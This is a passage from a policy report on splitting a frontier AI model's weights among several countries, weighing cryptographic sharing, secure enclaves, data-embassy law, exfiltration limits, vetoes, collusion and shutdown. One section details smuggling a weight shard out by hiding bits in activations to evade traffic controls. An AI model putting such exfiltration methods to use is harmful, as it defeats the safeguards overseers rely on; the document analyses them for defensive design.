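Mixture-of-experts models have a problem that the models in the table don't. The router chooses experts based on hidden numbers, so the sites don't know which experts to run. They could run all of them, but that means computing with a trillion weights per token instead of 50 billion. They could instead reveal the choice, which would tell them something about the user's text but probably little about the weights.

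### Why results from one building do not carry over

Each round of messages takes at least as long as one crossing between the sites. Ma and colleagues estimate the total time for a pass with a formula that, counting one crossing of d seconds per round, is

T = T_comp + 2B / S + R × d

where T_comp is the computing time, B the data each party sends, S the speed of the line and R the number of rounds. Inside one building, d is so small that thousands of rounds hardly matter.

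*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) measured two kinds of multiparty computation on BERT-Base and estimated how long they would take on different networks. The version that converts numbers into binary digits took 5.2 seconds over a fast local network and 182 seconds with the same bandwidth and a round trip of 70 milliseconds. Function secret sharing went from 1.3 seconds to 33. Since only the delay differs, these increases correspond to about 2,500 and 450 communication rounds for the 12-layer model. The projections by Ma and colleagues correspond to about 1,100 rounds for their version of function secret sharing, so the count seems to vary a lot between implementations.

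The assumed model has five times as many layers. If the number of communication rounds grows in proportion and each round takes 40 milliseconds across the Atlantic, the time spent waiting alone, calculated from these assumed values, would be as follows.

| Method | Rounds per token | Wait per token | A 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function secret sharing, lower count | 2,250 | 90 seconds | 12.5 hours |
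| Function secret sharing, higher count | 5,500 | 3.7 minutes | 31 hours |
| Conversion to binary digits | 12,500 | 8.3 minutes | 2.9 days |

Splitting readable layers between the same two sites adds 80 milliseconds per token. Faster chips would not shorten the waits in the table. Huang, Maeng and Suh expect computing to keep improving faster than long-distance networks. That would favour homomorphic encryption, because its speed hardly depends on the network. But even in a projection where computing improves a hundred times more than networks, homomorphic encryption struggles to match function secret sharing once the keys are in place.

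Partners could avoid the delay by putting the computing parties next to each other, but then one government could seize them all. Huang, Maeng and Suh describe a similar problem with commercial services. The method is safe only if the parties don't collude, which is hard to guarantee when one provider runs all the servers in one place.

Processing many requests together raises total output. With 128 requests at a time and the 70-millisecond round trip, the two methods handled 25 and 51 times as many requests per second as they did one at a time. Each user still waits for every round, and traffic grows with the number of requests. In tests by Ma and colleagues, BERT-Base sent about 7 megabytes per token in each direction. Scaled to the assumed model's width and depth, that is roughly 370 megabytes per token, compared with 16 kilobytes for readable activations. A 100-gigabit line could carry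 only about 34 tokens per second for all users together (calculated from assumed values).

### How many parties, and what they may do

In the two-party designs, America and Europe could recover the weights by adding their shares. The dealer and either site could also recover them, because the dealer knows the random masks. If Japan is the dealer, any two of the three countries can therefore collude to obtain the complete model, whereas under a unanimous split of readable weights any two would still lack 333 gigabytes.

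More parties make collusion harder. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests of secret-shared neural networks with 11 to 63 parties over a simulated network with a 40-millisecond round trip. Nine founders would therefore not be too many in principle.

According to the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), most systems assume that all parties follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A party that refuses to send its messages stops the calculation without learning anything about the data, which is what partners would want after a seizure. A party that keeps participating but sends false numbers is more dangerous, and the survey notes that existing systems resist this less well.

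### Sharing only some of the layers

A less demanding option is to secret-share a few layers and split the rest in readable form. At the lower round count, each shared layer adds about 1.5 seconds per token across the Atlantic. In the running example, America and Europe could share layers 1 and 2, so that neither held the start of the model in readable form. In the experiments on hiding layers from customers, these were the layers that low-budget attacks failed to rebuild. The three-site circuit would slow from 0.23 seconds per token to about 3.2 (calculated from assumed values), which is too slow for chat but acceptable for short answers. This design seems to have no published tests, and a government with a large cluster could still retrain the two shared layers along with the forty it lacks.

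Some systems described as multiparty computation offer weaker protection. In Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, the model's owner keeps the first and last layers and gives the rest to outside servers in readable form, so the system is only as secure as an ordinary split between layers. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights ran at 0.7 to 4.3 tokens per second over the internet, compared with about 40 on one machine. Three servers calculated each block of layers independently, and the owner accepted a result only if a majority agreed. This might interest governments because one dishonest server could not corrupt the answer.

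### Shards inside secure hardware

Trusted execution environments, also called secure enclaves, add far less computing overhead than cryptography. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks that put the slowdown below 7%. However, their secrecy depends on the chip, because enclave designs such as *SpliTEE* (2026) assume that even the server's operator cannot see inside the enclave.

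Enclaves are more useful when partners also split the model by layer. Each site would run its twenty layers inside enclaves, and key servers in the other two countries would release the decryption key for that site's shard only to approved software. Anyone who seized a site and turned off its machines would have an encrypted file and no key. If they kept the machines running, the other sites would stop replying. If they broke the chip's protection, they would get only a third of the model.

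The approved software could also erase the shard unless it regularly received a signed permission from abroad, much like the kill switches in MacAskill's plan but inside the chip. Requiring a new permission after a set number of tokens would be safer than requiring one after a set time, because a host may be able to tamper with the machine's clock. Enclaves could also fix the weakness of morphing between permanent neighbours, since staff at a site would see neither the matrices nor the site's own weights.

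Governments and companies have tried joint approval of this kind once, on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions to a single enclave. Each side could approve or refuse every calculation, and the enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both had approved. Once set up, the evaluation took under two hours.

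The pilot tested whether two organisations could enforce joint consent to a calculation. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the questions were public too, so neither side risked anything. Neither tried to seize the machine, and the whole model was in one place. Beers and Toner write that the foundational research problems are solved but that the largest models would need significant engineering work.

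### Compared with splitting readable weights

| Arrangement | What one seized site holds | Who could collude to get the weights | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable layers at three sites | A third of the trained model | All three sites; two could retrain the rest | 0.23 seconds of delay |
| The same layers inside enclaves | A third of the model, if the chip's protection fails | All three sites, if they can break their chips | The same delay, plus up to about 7% more computing |
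| Secret shares at two sites, with a dealer | Random-looking numbers | Any two of the three | At least 90 seconds of delay |
| Encrypted weights, divided key | Encrypted weights and one key part | Enough key holders to decrypt | One reply from the partners, plus thousands of times more computing |

Whether cryptography is worth using depends on how much computation a party that seized a site would need to rebuild the missing layers. With only secret shares, it would have to train the model from scratch. If rebuilding from readable layers takes 40% of the original computation, the figure from 2018, secret sharing makes the seizing party wait 2.5 times as long but makes the service about 400 times slower, which few partners would accept. If recorded activations let a site rebuild the model with 1% of the original computation, secret sharing would make the wait 100 times as long. It would also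 make the recordings useless, because they would contain only random-looking numbers.

The partners would lose much of this benefit if they had trained the model in readable pieces, because each site could have kept a copy of its own twenty layers. Training on shares from the start would avoid this, but it would multiply the computation needed for a run that already takes months. The partners could instead send the shares to countries that took no part in the training. A government that seized one of those sites would get nothing useful, though the countries that trained the model might still have their old layers.

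## Who controls the sites: legal orders, collusion, outages and copied shards

Splitting a model among three countries protects it only if three independent parties control the sites. If one company ran all three, its home government could order it to hand over every shard without anyone entering a building abroad.

### Orders given at home

The best-known dispute over an order of this kind began in December 2013, when American agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for everything in a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft handed over the account data it kept in the United States but refused to import the emails, which were in its data centre in Dublin. The case lasted more than four years, as the Supreme Court of the United States recounts in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018). A trial court held Microsoft in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that decision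 in 2016, finding that the law did not authorise applying the warrant to data abroad. Ireland filed a brief that supported neither side.

Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, adding a section to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The agents got a new warrant, and the Supreme Court ended the case because there was nothing left to decide.

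The act covers customers' data, so it might apply to a shard that the partners stored with an American cloud company, but probably not to weights that the company itself owned. It also requires a warrant from a judge, according to *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate. Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers abroad.

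A government that wanted a powerful model would probably use emergency powers or pressure the company's executives. The Dublin case still matters because Microsoft could have complied from its own offices by retrieving the emails and sending them to the United States. If an American company ran all three sites in the running example, an American order could make it hand over the 667 gigabytes in Europe and Japan in the same way.

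Other governments have similar powers. The U.S. Department of Justice argues in *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* that the act only codified an established principle. The department adds that the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, requires every member state to be able to compel providers on its territory to disclose data they control, wherever they store it. Richard points out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence services at home and abroad.

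Companies can't promise to resist legal orders. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*.

Choosing a European company may not be enough either. BSA, a software industry association, notes that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider under American jurisdiction, wherever it is based. A European operator with a large American business could therefore be in the same position as Microsoft. France's SecNumCloud scheme certifies cloud services that are protected against foreign laws. Richard reports that these services cost 25% to 40% more than uncertified ones from the same provider.

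There are also few operators to choose from. Three American companies have 63% of the European cloud market, according to Richard. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. They advise a partnership of mid-sized countries to use as little foreign-owned computing power as possible, and warn that renting it creates vulnerabilities that grow over time.

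### One operator behind several sites

An operator can also access its sites without a legal order. Large companies manage their data centres remotely, and their machines install any update that carries the company's digital signature. A few lines of code added to one update could make every site send its shard to the same address. Morphing would not help, because shards copied at the same moment fit together. A spy or bribed employee with the right account could do as much damage as the company's management.

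The partners can reduce this risk by separating three things.

| Separate at each site | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs it | An order to one company yields every shard | Orders from the host country, or from any country where the company does business |
| The key that signs its software | One malicious update copies every shard | Flaws in code that all the sites have approved |
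| Staff and administrator accounts | One dishonest employee reaches every shard | Cooperation between employees at different sites |

If three national companies installed updates from the same supplier without checking them, that supplier would control the model. The enclaves described in the last section have a similar weakness, because they run only approved software and so depend on who approves it. To prevent this, engineers working for the host country at each site would have to read every update and build the program themselves before signing it.

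Separation slows the work, because an urgent security fix would need approval in each country and engineers looking for a fault could not log in to their partners' machines. The sites only have to agree on a format for exchanging activations, so each could write its own software for its own layers.

The chips are harder to separate. All three sites would probably buy them from NVIDIA, which writes and signs the firmware, the low-level software built into the chips. The US government could order NVIDIA to produce a harmful update. The sites could refuse new firmware, but then they would also miss security fixes.

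### Estonia's data embassy

In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on a legal way to protect a data centre from its host country. Estonia wanted to be able to run essential government services from abroad after a large cyberattack or an invasion, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept*. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up "data embassy" in Luxembourg* lists the treasury, pension and identity-document systems among the ten databases chosen for storage. Luxembourg supplied the data centre "along with immunity", one of its officials told Euronews (2019). A commercial cloud provider could not have offered that immunity.

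The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill by which Luxembourg's government asked parliament to approve the agreement, includes the full text. Its main protections are:

- Luxembourg's officials, police and soldiers may not enter without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action.
- Luxembourg may not search or requisition the premises, and Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process.
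- The stored data count as Estonia's state archives, so Luxembourg may not search or seize them.
- Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.
- Either country can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment to Estonia's representative.

A partnership could apply most of these terms to a shard. The notice period would be especially useful, because a host that wanted to leave would have to keep protecting its site for two years, and by then the shard might be out of date.

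Other terms would need changing. Despite the nickname, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and the agreement gives people no immunity. Luxembourg could not search the machines, but it could arrest a technician who knew the passwords. A government could also declare an emergency as a pretext for entering. Someone can copy a shard in minutes, but arbitration could take months to begin. Disputes would go to three arbitrators, and if one country refused to appoint one, the other would have to wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to step in.

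The partners may want to inspect or limit the data leaving a site, but the communications rule in Estonia's agreement, if copied exactly, would forbid the host to do so.

The partners also have to decide who gets the immunity. Estonia trusts Luxembourg to host its data embassy and keeps control of the data there. If the European shard were in an American data embassy, the United States would control two of the three shards. The immunity should therefore belong to the project as an international organisation, with staff from several countries. Luxembourg hosted data centres of international organisations before Estonia's data embassy opened there.

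### When the host or its enemies turn hostile

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes dangers that legal immunity can't remove. A host government could use local laws to make a company disclose data or change its operations. Host countries could also gain leverage over the United States if it came to depend on facilities that are expensive to move. Foreign intelligence services and insiders might steal weights or sabotage the machines.

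The paper sets out questions for a nine-month project, so it doesn't yet estimate how likely these dangers are. It concludes that none of them necessarily rules out foreign hosting, and that the risk depends on the host country, the operator and the kind of work done at the site.

Brookings points out that an agreement with the host can't guarantee a building's physical safety. Its most concrete example is the Iranian drone attack of 1 March 2026, which damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage.

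Destroying one site of a split model gives the attacker no weights, but under a unanimous rule it stops the model in all three countries. An enemy would only have to hit the least defended site, so each partner would have a strong interest in the others' air defences.

### Limiting what leaves a site

A shard of 333 gigabytes takes under five minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. The usual defence is to pass all outgoing data through a device that limits the traffic. This works well for a site that holds a whole model and sends out only text. If each token takes four bytes, a service that generates 100,000 tokens per second sends about 400 kilobytes per second, and at that rate a terabyte would take 29 days to leave.

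Activations make the limit much less useful, because they take up thousands of times as much space as text. The table shows how long it would take to copy a 333-gigabyte shard out of a site that could send only as much data as the service needs at 100,000 tokens per second. Earlier sections describe the compressed forms, and all figures are calculated from assumed values.

| What the site normally sends | Rate needed | Time to send the shard |
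|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 13 gigabits per second | 3.4 minutes |
| Activations stored in four bits | 3.5 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| Activations reduced to 82 numbers per token | 0.13 gigabits per second | 5.6 hours |
| Chosen tokens only | 0.003 gigabits per second | 9.6 days |

In the running example, only the Japanese site could work under the tightest limit. It would need a higher limit whenever the partners trained the model together, because it would then have to send gradients to Europe.

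Limiting where a site can send data helps more than limiting how much it can send. If the device lets the European site connect only to its partners, a thief there can't send the shard anywhere else. The thief could still send it to the next site in the chain, in Japan, by replacing the last bit of each activation with a bit of the shard. This would change the activations so little that the model would probably work as before. Under the assumed values, the whole shard would reach Japan in about 54 minutes without increasing traffic.

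Inspectors could look for hidden data by rerunning a sample of requests at the site and comparing the results with what it sent. But chips don't always round the same way, so small differences would not prove theft.

These controls work against hackers, dishonest employees and a foreign head office, but do little against the host government, which could bypass the device or carry the shard out on a drive.

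### Outages

If each site works a fraction p of the time and the sites fail independently, a k-of-n arrangement works for a fraction

A = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Each term is the probability that exactly i sites are working. If every site is needed, the formula reduces to pⁿ. Five sites that each work 99.9% of the time then keep the model running 99.5% of the time, which means about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with nine for a single site.

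The table gives the downtime for other rules, how many hosts would have to refuse to run the model to stop it, and how many would have to collude to run it against the others' wishes.

| Rule | Expected downtime per year | Refusals that stop the model | Hosts that can run it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 44 hours | 1 | 5 |
| 3-of-3 | 26 hours | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 1.6 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.3 seconds | 3 | 3 |
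| 6-of-9 | Under 0.01 seconds | 4 | 6 |

The downtime figures below a minute are unrealistic because sites don't fail independently. A faulty update, a war or a flaw in a shared chip design can stop several sites at once, and the Iranian strikes damaged three facilities on the same day. If a shared fault stopped all the sites 0.01% of the time, even a 3-of-5 service would be down for about 53 minutes a year. Separate software at each site would make the service more reliable as well as more secure.

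The partners can also avoid most outages without lowering the threshold. The system that Long and colleagues designed for volunteers keeps several copies of each block so that the system keeps working when a participant leaves. Each country could run its shard in two buildings far apart. If the buildings failed independently, a 5-of-5 service would be down for less than three minutes a year. No country would hold more of the model than before, but each would have to guard two buildings.

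### Vetoes

A second building doesn't help when a government decides to shut down the site it hosts. Under a unanimous rule, the technology lets any host stop the model, whether to prevent a dangerous use or to demand a trade concession or a larger share of the profits.

Some people want to split the model because of this veto. Forethought wants a project in which no single country controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the developers have time to pause, even for a few months. A smaller country might also want to host a site that the others need, as insurance. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries relying on foreign AI could lose access or get worse service, and a host that could stop the model for everyone would be harder to cut off.

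A 5-of-5 split could paralyse the project, because it would give every host a veto over the model's daily operation. Forethought's note lists bureaucracy as a drawback of any international project, since it could let competitors catch up or lead to mistakes that end in AI taking over. The note also favours a smaller group over a project led by the United Nations, partly because of the risk of stalemate in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

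Giving every host a veto goes further than Forethought's plan, which requires broad agreement only for major decisions. A physical split applies to major and ordinary decisions alike, so every token would need the consent of every host. The veto would be narrower if sites kept weaker, complete models for urgent work.

A host country's threat to stop the model is credible only if the country can bear the consequences. It would lose the service too, and its partners could impose sanctions. A small country that depends on a larger one for defence might not dare to refuse. The threat grows stronger as hospitals, banks and armies rely more on the model, unless they have an alternative.

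A host can also refuse covertly by announcing repairs or slowing its machines, and the others may not be able to tell whether the fault is real. The partners could agree in advance that a site which stays offline for, say, 30 days loses its veto. They would need an encrypted backup of its shard in another country, with the key divided among the remaining partners. But those partners could then collude to open the backup at any time.

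### Collusion among allies

Friendly governments are less likely than rivals to misuse a veto but more likely to collude, so the partners can't get rid of both problems by choosing different hosts. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two governments could agree in private to run the model, and the third might not find out.

Five of the founders already share intelligence, which would make it easier to set up Forethought's project but also easier for those five to collude. Under the six-of-nine rule, they would need only one more founder's agreement to decrypt the weights.

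The same rule causes a problem for the United States, which would have enough votes to block any major decision but couldn't stop six of the other eight founders from decrypting the weights. Washington would probably insist that decryption always require its part of the key. The partners could divide the key that way while still requiring five other founders to agree.

Morphing relies on an honest majority, which is little help with three governments because any two of them form a majority and may have most of the machines. Requiring all three to agree would protect the partners better, though two hosts could still pool their shards and try to rebuild the third host's.

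### Inspecting and switching off the model

Long and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. If nobody holds all the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them, so safety researchers could not examine the model's inner workings and people could run harmful services without fearing that the authorities would shut them down. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should monitor the model's behaviour together and publish measurements that outsiders can check.

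The worry that a split model would be hard to disable is much weaker for national sites, because everyone knows where they are. If the model needs every site to run, any host country can switch it off, so it is easier to stop than an ordinary model. A lower threshold makes shutdown harder. Under a 3-of-5 rule, where any three of the five sites can run the model, three countries would have to stop their sites, so two that had found a serious danger could not shut it down alone.

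Splitting a model across sites makes it harder to inspect. Outsiders can still test it by asking it questions, but some safety work depends on tracing information through all the layers to see how the model reaches an answer, and each site can see only its own layers. If the sites combined their activations, researchers could trace the whole process, but anyone who stole the combined records could use them to train replacements for the layers they lacked.

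The partners could limit this risk by letting researchers study a few thousand conversations at a time and deleting the records afterwards. Five thousand conversations of 2,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, 1% of the billion that NVIDIA used to train its replacement layers for Llama. Inspectors could also send the same analysis program to every site and receive only summaries of the results. Neither method would let researchers or inspectors search the weights freely, as they could if the whole model were in one place.
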